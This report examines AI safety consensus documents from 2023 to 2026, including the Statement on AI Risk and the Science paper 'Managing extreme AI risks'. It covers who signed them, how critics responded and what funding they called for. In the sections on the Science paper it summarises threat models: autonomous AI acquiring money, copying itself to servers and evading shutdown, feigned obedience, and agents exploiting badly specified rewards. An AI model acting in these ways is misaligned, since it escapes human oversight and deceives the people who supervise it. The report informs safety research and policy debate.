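# Consensus statements and research-priority documents on AI safety, and whether they changed academic research

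## What are these documents, and whom were they meant to bring together?

Since 2023, university professors, company researchers and full-time AI safety specialists have put their names to joint documents on the risks of advanced AI. The four main ones are the Statement on AI Risk (the Statement), a single sentence released by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety in May 2023; "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" (the Science paper), by 25 researchers, published in *Science* in May 2024; the International AI Safety Report (the Report), published in January 2025 and again in February 2026; and the Singapore Consensus, a list of research problems that scientists drew up around meetings in Singapore in 2025 and 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning, signed the Statement, is first author of the Science paper, chairs the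 Report and served on the committees for both editions of the Singapore Consensus.

The lists of names mix university machine-learning researchers with people who work on AI safety or on alignment (making AI systems act in accordance with human values), two groups that for years had little to do with each other. The safety and alignment researchers work mostly at nonprofits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research, in teams inside AI companies, and in a few university centres such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley. The groups overlap, and Russell belongs to both. The meaning of "AI safety" is also unsettled. In its plain sense the term covers any research that aims to prevent harm from AI systems, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that this definition is in tension with how the field's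 own researchers and organisations talk.

### Why the two groups worked apart

Academics earn standing through peer review, but many AI safety researchers post their findings on LessWrong, a web forum of the rationalist community, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where newcomers must first win the trust of existing members. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, complains that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, collected other reasons in 2023 from safety researchers outside universities. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and that nobody wanted to write them. Some safety work does go through peer review. *Whose Safety?* (2026),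 a survey of 69,290 papers from ten venues, found that the technical part of this work appears mostly at the ordinary machine-learning and language-processing conferences.

The vocabularies also drifted apart. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts, two-thirds of them academics, how well they knew certain terms. Among the academics, 70% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term stands for the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The figure was 63% for "scalable oversight", roughly the problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check, and 30% for "the AI alignment problem". (Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of all respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed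 results imply that at least 37% had, and they are safer to rely on.) The safety researchers, in turn, knew less than the others about some standard machine-learning concepts.

The groups in Field's survey also stood far apart on extreme risk. On a five-point scale of agreement, academics averaged 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57 for the claim that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. But both groups tended to agree that technical AI researchers should be concerned about such risks, with academics averaging 3.95 and safety researchers 4.71. Many academics therefore doubted the size of the danger but still thought it a proper subject for their field, and a carefully worded joint document could accommodate that position. The sample is weak, because only about a tenth of the 1,090 people Field wrote to replied, and only about ten of those were safety researchers, most of them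 from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about a religious recruiter.

Funding was split in the same way. US federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, so safety organisations turned to donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where a given sum does the most good. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI, some of them at universities. It is also the main funder of Transformer, though Transformer's article is critical. *Field Building and the Epistemic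 Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes the result as an "epistemic community", a group with its own shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge, which include web forums, career advice, forecasting, prize competitions and papers. It adds that the community's members have already spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

A third group, AI ethics researchers, concentrates on harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, and has its own conferences. Its relations with the safety community remain difficult. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said of a conference intended for both groups that "the safety groups have money and presence".

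### What a name on each document means

The Center for AI Safety announced a "historic coalition" that included AI scientists, philosophers, climate scientists and the chief executives of AI companies. The Singapore organisers wanted to gather scientists from different countries and competing companies around problems they all have an interest in solving. The organisers of the four documents did not describe their task as reconciling professors with alignment researchers, but the name lists include both groups. The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus lists Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the oldest alignment organisation, alongside Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon and Minlie Huang of Tsinghua. The Science paper is much more academic, and 24 of its 25 authors give a university affiliation.

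The commitment these people made depends on the kind of document. People who sign a statement endorse a text they may not have helped write, and they may have reservations that readers never see. In the one-sentence Statement, for example, the signers agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a worldwide priority, alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), staff verified each signer by email or personal contact.

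A co-authored position paper commits people more strongly, because each author is responsible for the whole argument, including the recommendations. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) call *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* a "short consensus paper", but the consensus is among its 25 authors. They note in the same abstract that researchers do not agree on how extreme risks arise or how to manage them.

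An evidence synthesis summarises existing research without recommending policy. Of these kinds of document, it is the weakest evidence of what the people named on it believe. The second edition of the Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual in the writing or advisory groups, or even those of its chair. Governments and international organisations nominated the members of its advisory panel, who gave only technical feedback. A researcher who thinks talk of extinction is overblown can therefore contribute to the Report without inconsistency.

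A research agenda sets out which problems researchers should work on. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) specifies that the people it names took part in the meeting and comment rounds in their individual capacities. Agreeing that a problem deserves study is easier than agreeing on how dangerous it is. For example, two people can both want better tests of whether a model could help an attacker, one because she expects the tests to find a danger and the other because he expects them to settle the question.

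| Document | Kind | Date | People | Drafting | What its backers want |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Statement | Signed statement | 30 May 2023 | Open list of signers | The Center for AI Safety issued one sentence and collected signatures | A global priority on reducing the risk of extinction |
| The Science paper | Co-authored position paper | 20 May 2024 | 25 authors | The authors wrote it jointly and submitted it to a journal | At least a third of AI R&D budgets for safety and ethical use; enforceable government oversight |
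| The Report | Evidence synthesis | January 2025; February 2026 | 2026 edition: over 30 writers, over 100 experts in all | 2026 edition: the writers draft; government nominees, senior academics, companies and civil society comment | A shared understanding of the evidence; no specific policy |
| The Singapore Consensus | Research agenda | May 2025; July 2026 | Over 100 participants for each edition | A committee circulates a draft; participants comment in writing and at a meeting | Research, and funding for it, on a list of technical safety problems |

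The four documents are not independent. The 2025 Singapore Consensus took much of its material from the 2025 edition of the Report, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as an "agenda-focused complement" to the Report. Russell contributed to all four, as signer, author, senior adviser and committee member. Because of this overlap, the documents are weaker evidence of broad agreement than if four separate groups had reached the same view.

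### Earlier attempts

Academics and safety researchers had signed a joint letter before, in 2015. It followed a private conference that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held in Puerto Rico in early January. By 11 January, over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The signers listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) include Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun from mainstream machine learning, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, whose writings had done much to start the alignment field. The letter mildly recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction. An attached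 paper, later published in *AI Magazine* as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), gave examples of such research in economics, law, computer security and other fields. On 15 January Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced $10 million in grants for the research it recommended, as the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported at the time.

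Two years later the same institute gathered researchers at Asilomar in California to agree on principles for AI. Its staff compiled a draft from existing reports and surveyed the attendees beforehand. Small groups then revised the text at the meeting, and a final survey measured support for every version of each principle. The 23 final principles each had the support of at least 90% of participants, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). Dan Weld, a University of Washington computer scientist who signed, said he was bothered by the principle that warned against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. He thought it implied that superhuman AI was close, which he called a distraction from nearer problems such as job loss.

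The third forerunner, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was far more confrontational. Published on 22 March 2023, it called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, publicly and verifiably for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to a pause, and that the laboratories and outside experts should write shared safety protocols during the pause. It also asked for "robust public funding for technical AI safety research". The letter has gathered 31,810 signatures, though the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) admits that some early names were added maliciously and that not every signer agreed with all of it.

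The pause that the letter called for never happened. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told AIM for *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure* that any company that stopped would have lost ground to its competitors. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who signed the letter, counts it a success because it "put the safety issue and the risk issue on the public agenda". He may be right, but he is judging an effort he supported, and the public agenda was already changing after ChatGPT's release four months before the letter.

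### What would count as an effect

The 2015 letter and the pause letter suggest two different kinds of success. The 2015 letter had research grants behind it within days, while the pause letter got people talking about a risk. The four main documents could have succeeded in either way, and each kind of success would leave different evidence.

Research behaviour here means the topics researchers choose, the papers they publish, the grants they seek and the people they work with. If the documents changed it, the safety share (AI safety papers as a percentage of all papers in a stated set) should rise after they appeared by more than its earlier trend would predict. A rise alone would be weak evidence, because it could have other causes. Transformer reports that safety has become a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students and attributes this to the spread of the idea of transformative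 AI, without mentioning any joint document. Better evidence would tie a change to a particular text: a funder who builds a grant programme on the Singapore priorities, a professor who names the Science paper as the reason for switching topics, or a rise in joint papers between university groups and safety nonprofits that had never worked together.

Another problem is that people who sign such documents are often already persuaded. Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, signed the 2015 letter and the pause letter, then co-founded an AI governance initiative at his university. His work did change, but his concern dates back at least eight years before the pause letter. Change among people who did not sign would be more useful to find, but harder.

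Legitimacy is acceptance by other researchers, funders or governments that a concern, or a group, deserves to be taken seriously. Signs of it are easier to find, such as a leading journal publishing an argument that would once have seemed eccentric, ministers writing forewords, or officials inviting safety researchers onto panels and into advisory posts. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to the advisory panel of the 2026 Report, which is a sign of legitimacy whether or not any laboratory changed its research plans. But governments called for the Report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, so the concern already had considerable official acceptance before the first edition existed.

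Both effects can be real, and one can lead to the other. If acceptance makes a topic safe for a doctoral student to choose or a public funder to support, papers will follow, but slowly. Grants take time to award and a doctorate takes years, while a minister can write a foreword quickly. A document from 2025 or 2026 could therefore have already given its topic a lot of legitimacy but had almost no time to change what universities publish.

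## What did signers of the 2023 Statement on AI Risk agree to?

Signers of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* agreed to one 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The web page where people sign also has a short preamble about the statement's purpose, but signers endorse only the sentence.

### What the words commit a signer to

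Mitigating a risk means reducing it, so a signer need not believe that anyone can eliminate it. The word also leaves the method open. One signer may want governments to ban the training of more powerful models, another may want more funding for interpretability (research on what happens inside a model), and the head of an AI company may think the company's own safety team is the best mitigation available.

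The phrase "the risk of extinction from AI" presupposes that the risk exists, so someone who puts it at zero cannot consistently sign. Any probability above zero fits the wording, and a very low one may be enough to justify making mitigation a global priority. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths, not counting the generations who would never be born. A signer who puts the chance at 0.1% and one who puts it at 90% can therefore endorse the same statement, though they would probably disagree about policy. The statement also gives no date, so signers may expect the danger within five years or in the next century.

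Signers did not have to endorse any particular cause of extinction. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that they had not specified what the risks were, how severe they were, how to reduce them or who should do it. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, named some risks in an email to CBS MoneyWatch, which Bova summarised for *Entrepreneur*. They were bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics, misinformation on a global scale, and a dependence on AI that would make it disruptive to shut the systems down. Shortly before the launch, the Center had also discussed four routes to disaster that Bengio had described. A malicious person could give an AI system a destructive goal, a badly specified goal could lead it astray, it could adopt harmful sub-goals on the way to a harmless end, or something like natural selection could favour selfish systems.

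The phrase "a global priority" is open to interpretation. On the day of the launch, the philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan published a reply. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) reserved the phrase for the most important and urgent problems that humanity faces. Two days later, the security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had understood himself to be agreeing only that the world should spend as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". The headline of the Center's own press release went further than the statement, putting the risk of extinction "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signers had not agreed to that ranking, since the word "alongside" in the statement leaves open whether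 the risks are equal in size.

Schneier also wrote, after seeing the headlines, that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He said he had been thinking about the comparison with pandemics and nuclear weapons and should have focused on the word "extinction". He added that he should learn not to sign group statements. The Center for AI Safety still listed him as a signer in October 2024, so a count of signatures includes at least one person who rejected the claim about extinction.

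### Why the Center kept it to one sentence

Hendrycks wanted AI experts to be able to sign even if they disagreed about particular risks and remedies. The Center "didn't want to push for a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because that would dilute the message, he told the *New York Times* (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). He also thought "people might object to small details" in a longer text (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*).

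Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless people make a vast effort to prevent it, also signed. He explained to Fast Company that the sentence sounds true both to someone who thinks the problem is more or less under control and to someone who holds his own view, and added, "That's a tent large enough to include me." Schneier signed too. The Center made the statement acceptable to both men by leaving out almost everything they disagree about, so nobody can tell from the list alone how worried any signer is.

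In the preamble, the Center says it wanted to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures share that concern. In game theory and philosophy, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Ten professors in a department might each worry about extinction from AI but be willing to say so only if two colleagues did. Each would take the others' silence as a lack of concern, and all ten would stay silent. An anonymous survey would help a little by showing them that concern is widespread, but not which colleagues share it. A public list of names does more, because each professor can see who else is on it and assume that the others have looked too. Hendrycks thought the AI community was in roughly this position. He told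 Roose that many people expressed such concerns in private while most believed there were only "a handful of doomers".

The Statement could affect research by making the topic seem less risky to choose. A doctoral student who wants to study the control of advanced AI needs a supervisor, sympathetic referees and eventually a hiring committee, and she may expect some of these people to laugh at her. Now she can point out that Hinton signed the Statement instead of defending the premise from scratch. People who might have laughed also know that he signed, so they may hold back or take a second look. If a few students go ahead, the next one can point to them as well as to the famous signers. But any of these steps can fail. A supervisor may respect Hinton and still think the topic unpublishable, and a professor who signs has not promised to supervise or hire anyone.

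Commenters on the LessWrong announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, described the mechanism in similar terms. One, who admitted never having been to an academic conference, imagined a researcher there wondering whether colleagues would laugh if the subject came up. Another said many academics would find it useful to know who at their own institution had signed, since few of them would collaborate with Hinton, Russell or Hassabis, and that the Center seemed slow to publish new signatures. Someone helping the organisers replied that a team was verifying and adding names as quickly as it could.

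The list became more useful to students looking for supervisors. In October 2024 it included at least 15 people from the University of Toronto, ten of them under the heading "AI Scientists", so a student there could find several candidates. It would have been much less help at a university with one signer or none.

### Who signed

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the launch on 30 May 2023, according to Roose. The statement went first to a few well-known experts, including Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely, and then to the big AI companies, where some employees signed. The chief executives of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

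The academics included Hinton and Bengio, who shared a Turing Award (the highest prize in computing) for their work on neural networks, and writers of the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning. The Center for AI Safety also highlighted AI professors from Chinese universities and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Signers from outside research included a former president of Estonia and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. Meyer asked McKibben why he would risk drawing attention away from climate change. He said the world had ignored climate warnings 35 years earlier, and he hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time.

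None of Meta's leaders signed, including Yann LeCun, who led AI research there and shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. Elon Musk did not sign either, though he had signed the pause letter two months earlier. That letter had gathered more than 1,000 names at first, but few from the leading AI companies. Altman had complained that it lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. The Statement is no more nuanced, as Meyer noted, but it does not ask for a pause.

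Undark reported that hundreds of signers identified themselves as "AI Scientists". The Center lists everyone else under "Other Notable Figures", but the two headings are only a rough guide to expertise. In the October 2024 list, the AI Scientists include a director of marketing science at Meta, while the other notable figures include Yudkowsky and James Mickens, a Harvard professor of computer science.

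### Why people sign what they only partly believe

In April and May 2023, just before the Statement came out, the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec asked signers of the pause letter why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), they emailed the first hundred signers with public addresses and nearly every early signer connected to MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, including 21 interviews. People without time for an interview could fill in an online form. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company chiefs. The students wrote the paper for a course, without peer review, and admit to "unabashed sampling bias". Their study did not include anyone who had refused to sign the letter.

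Almost none of the participants had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed the letter, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of it warn about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signer had not read the whole text. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document and that "you weigh it up".

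The signers shared a belief that companies were moving too fast. Some wanted to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down, while others wanted regulators or the public to pay attention. Their own worries were often more immediate than extinction, and included misinformation, emotional attachment to chatbots, job losses and the power of a few large companies. Exceptions included James Koppel, who argued that a 1% chance of wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to pursue powerful AI.

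At least five of the participants also signed the Statement: Vardi, Rosman, Andrew Barto, Phillip Isola and Alessandro Saffiotti. Some of the Statement's signers therefore probably also had reasons that readers would not guess from the text. Another signer, Scott Niekum, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, talked to NPR about near-term effects on minority populations as well as long-term catastrophe (Michigan Public, 2023).

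Someone could sign the pause letter while supporting only part of it, but the Statement makes a single claim, about extinction. Someone whose main worry was misinformation had much less reason to sign it. The Statement's signers therefore probably took extinction more seriously than the pause letter's signers did, though Struckman and Kupiec did not test this. The Statement's comparison with other dangers may still have attracted some of them. In their interviews, Vardi and Isola had both raised the idea of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons.

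### Company leaders who sign and keep building

Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which promotes ethical AI development, called the Statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The reasoning is that warning people a product could end the world also advertises how powerful it is. Meyer thought the lack of detail suited company leaders, who could play up their technology without accepting any limit on what they did next. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff thought the executives were bluffing, like people who shout "hold me back", although he granted that most signers meant well.

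Hendrycks answers that the executives had held these concerns in private and that signing was their "coming-out". Both accounts could be true of the same person. Evidence that an executive had given something up would help distinguish them, but the Statement did not require this of signers. Altman's conduct that month is also ambiguous. He told a Senate subcommittee that AI needed regulation and supported licences for the makers of the largest models, but he also threatened to withdraw OpenAI from Europe over the EU's planned AI law, then took back the threat.

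The self-interest objection is much weaker against the rest of the list. A philosopher or an epidemiologist has no AI product to sell. The distinction is less clear among computer scientists, because some professors who signed, such as Samuel Bowman (New York University and Anthropic) and Elad Hazan (Princeton and Google DeepMind), also worked for AI companies. A self-interested signer may still be right about the danger.

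### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Baker also argued that hypothetical dangers distract the public and regulators from harms that AI already causes, such as biased algorithms, exploited labour and heavy use of resources. Lazar and colleagues asked why the signers had singled out extinction when their own preamble mentions other urgent risks. An editorial in *Nature* similarly called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on risk assessment, disagreed with the editorial. Hendrycks replied that ignoring present harms and attending only to them would be equally reckless.

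Some critics claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out what they would have to show. They say, for instance, that such talk increases hype and investment. They need evidence that hype has increased, that talk of extinction caused the increase, and that the increase draws attention away from present harms. The second step is doubtful because a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction.

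The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with preregistered hypotheses and 10,800 participants. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short lead texts about AI's benefits, its present harms, or extinction and similar catastrophes, while a control group read none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times* to keep the style constant. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

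As one would expect, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction claim were right, ratings of present harms should also have fallen. The adjusted P-values in the table account for the number of hypotheses tested, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as significant.

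| Study | What participants rated about present harms | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| 3 | AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 2 | Likelihood within ten years | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 3 | Likelihood within ten years | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
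| 2 | Impact if they occurred | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3 | Impact if they occurred | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven estimates points towards distraction, and it narrowly missed significance. The effect did not reappear in the larger Study 3, though that study had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. Still, the results fit poorly with the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. In Study 3, participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

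These experiments measured public opinion right after people read a few headlines. Critics are often more concerned about institutions, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A grant panel has a fixed budget, and a doctoral student can write only one thesis. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real?* (2025) argues for putting present harms first, partly because researchers' resources are limited. *Response to Statement on Existential Risk*, from Lazar's MINT Lab, recommends building research communities around the better-understood risks of existing systems, as the best protection against extinction too. Surveys of public opinion cannot show whether the Statement drew academics away from that work.

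Campaigners have also found reasons to talk less about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They concluded that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern, whereas campaigns about extinction have not mobilised people for long. Several of the researchers work for advocacy organisations, so they have a practical interest in what persuades people, but their result agrees with the Zurich finding that present harms worry people more.

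### A claim without an argument

The Statement contains no evidence. Andrew Ng, whose courses introduced many people to machine learning, replied a week later in *Existential Risk?* that he respected some of the signers but did not understand the fear, and asked for a conversation about realistic risks. Guillaume Lajoie and Sridhar, professors at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio then directed, also objected, although Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano, had signed. In *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, they compared the scenario to a familiar Hollywood plot.

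Lazar and colleagues suspected that most signers thought runaway AI was still some way off and would need a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. They inferred that more urgent risks deserved more weight, and Schneier agreed. But Lazar and colleagues did not ask the signers, and at least some, such as Yudkowsky, were far more alarmed.

A defender can reply that the evidence required depends on the stakes, which is the idea in the title *Big bang, low bar*. If the possible disaster is large enough, a small probability is a reason to act, even without proof. Koppel's argument about a 1% chance has the same form. The reply works only if the probability is not negligible, and the two sides disagree most about that. Defenders can cite expert opinion, such as a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. Critics can answer that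 such numbers are guesses about systems that did not exist in 2023, and that a long list of signatures adds more guesses. The Statement could not settle this disagreement because the Center had left out all the reasons that critics might examine. Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors published their reasons in *Science* a year later.

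## What did "Managing extreme AI risks" ask for, and did the money follow?

The Science paper asked governments to regulate advanced AI, and large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) had posted a first version online in October 2023, as *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, shortly before the summit at Bletchley Park. The final version came out on 20 May 2024, the day before the next summit, in Seoul. Its first reference is to the Statement.

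The final text is four pages long and reports no new experiments. *Science* ran it as a Policy Forum, its section for arguments about policy, according to Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*. In a University of Oxford press release (2024), Stuart Russell said the paper called for "strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry".

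### The argument

"Managing extreme AI risks" starts from the speed of AI progress. In 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten, and four years later AI systems were writing software. Bengio and colleagues saw no fundamental reason for progress to stop at the human level, and they thought companies could soon afford training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger than the latest ones. A note to the *Science* version points out that Alphabet, Google's parent company, held $113.8 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of 2022, while Sam Altman had put the cost of GPT-4 at more than $100 million. Alphabet's reserves could therefore have paid for about a thousand such models. AI also speeds up AI research. The paper concluded that people must take seriously the possibility that AI systems will outperform humans in many critical domains within this decade or the next.

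"Managing extreme AI risks" then discusses autonomy, meaning that a system can plan, act in the world and pursue goals. GPT-4 was not autonomous, but developers quickly adapted it to browse the web, run chemistry experiments and use other software. Bengio had already described, before the Statement, how an autonomous system might get a harmful goal from a malicious person or by accident, since nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably follow complex human values. Such a system could be hard to stop. Computer worms already spread and evade detection, and a capable AI system might also win people's trust, acquire money and copy itself to servers around the world.

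People could also lose control without any plotting by the AI. If AI systems become faster and cheaper than human workers, a company that insists on human checks may lose business to one that does not, and governments and armies face the same pressure. Over time, they might hand over important decisions to AI because each step looked sensible. "Managing extreme AI risks" warns that either route could end in large-scale loss of life and even human extinction.

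The *Science* version argues that too little research goes into safety, which it estimates at 1% to 3% of AI publications, citing work from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and its Emerging Technology Observatory. (Ashwin Acharya, one of the paper's 25 authors, co-wrote one of the cited studies.) It adds that more capable systems will not automatically be safer, and cites experiments in which larger language models did worse on certain tasks and others in which AI agents exploited badly specified rewards. If that is right, ordinary progress in AI will not solve these problems on its own, and somebody has to fund research on them.

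Finance, medicines and nuclear power all have regulators with real powers, and AI had nothing comparable. Bengio and colleagues wanted developers to register their models and report incidents, and regulators to test the most powerful systems before release. They said governments should be ready both to license and to pause the development of exceptionally capable systems. Until such laws exist, they wanted companies to make "if-then" commitments, which specify the safety measures a company will take if its model turns out to have a particular dangerous capability.

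Readers who expect AI progress to stall will see no urgency in the argument. Others may expect rapid progress but think developers can control a system's goals, or that commercial pressure will make them solve the problem because customers do not want a product that disobeys. The paper's recommendations do not depend on the forecast being right. The danger only has to be plausible enough to justify preparation, and testing models before release would also catch more ordinary faults.

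### What changed between the two versions

"Managing extreme AI risks" added the word "extreme" to the preprint's title, and Trevor Darrell, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, joined the preprint's 24 authors. The estimate of the safety share is also new. The section on regulation now includes safety cases, which are structured arguments by a developer that its system is acceptably safe. Regulators of air traffic control and medical devices already use them. Safety cases put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas the preprint relied mostly on regulators to find the dangers.

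The list of research problems grew from five to nine, divided into two groups. Solving the problems in one group would make AI systems reliably safe, while progress on the other would help governments regulate AI or limit the damage when safety measures fail.

| Purpose | Problem | What researchers would work on |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems | Oversight and honesty | Supervising systems that can produce false but convincing answers |
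| Safe systems | Robustness | Predictable behaviour in new situations and under attack |
| Safe systems | Interpretability and transparency | Understanding how a model reaches its decisions |
| Safe systems | Inclusive AI development | Reducing bias and reflecting the values of the many groups affected |
| Safe systems | Emerging challenges | Failures seen so far mainly in theory or the laboratory, such as feigned obedience |
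| Governance and damage control | Evaluation for dangerous capabilities | Finding out early whether a model could, say, help build a weapon |
| Governance and damage control | Evaluating alignment | Testing whether a model would use a dangerous ability, even if it behaves well in tests |
| Governance and damage control | Risk assessment | Estimating the danger in a real social setting, beyond the model itself |
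| Governance and damage control | Resilience | Defences against AI-enabled attacks and manipulation |

The published paper added inclusive AI development and resilience, which were missing from the preprint and matter to the dispute over present harms. A researcher who studies biased hiring software could fit under inclusive development, and someone who defends hospitals against cyberattacks could fit under resilience without any view on whether AI might escape human control. The expanded list therefore covers more people than the new title suggests.

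### A third of what?

"Managing extreme AI risks" asks major technology companies and public funders to allocate "at least one-third of their AI R&D ..." to safety. Bengio and colleagues describe this as comparable to funding for AI capabilities, but if a budget contains only safety and capabilities work, one third for safety leaves twice as much for capabilities.

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on making a model more capable, the minimum Altman gave for GPT-4, and has no other research costs. To meet the target, it must spend another $50 million on safety, a third of the $150 million total. If the next model costs a hundred times as much, the developer would have to spend $5 billion on safety. The required safety spending therefore grows with the cost of the models, unlike the budget of an ordinary grant programme.

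If money were divided in the same way as publications, raising the safety share from 1–3% to a third would multiply it by about 11 to 33. This is only a rough guide, because papers vary in cost and companies leave much of their work unpublished.

Deciding what counts as safety is harder. Training a chatbot on human judgments of its answers began partly as research on how to give AI systems the right goals, but it also made chatbots pleasant to use and so helped to sell them. An accountant could count its cost as either safety research or product development. The phrase "ethical use" broadens the category further, since it would include research on discrimination, privacy or misinformation.

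Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, uses a much narrower definition in its 2026 research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*. The programme will not fund research on fairness or bias unless it bears on the agenda's questions. It also excludes filters on a model's inputs and outputs, policy research, and attempts to find jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) that have no link to basic science. A company could plausibly count all of these towards its third, so two honest auditors could examine the same accounts and disagree about whether it had met the target.

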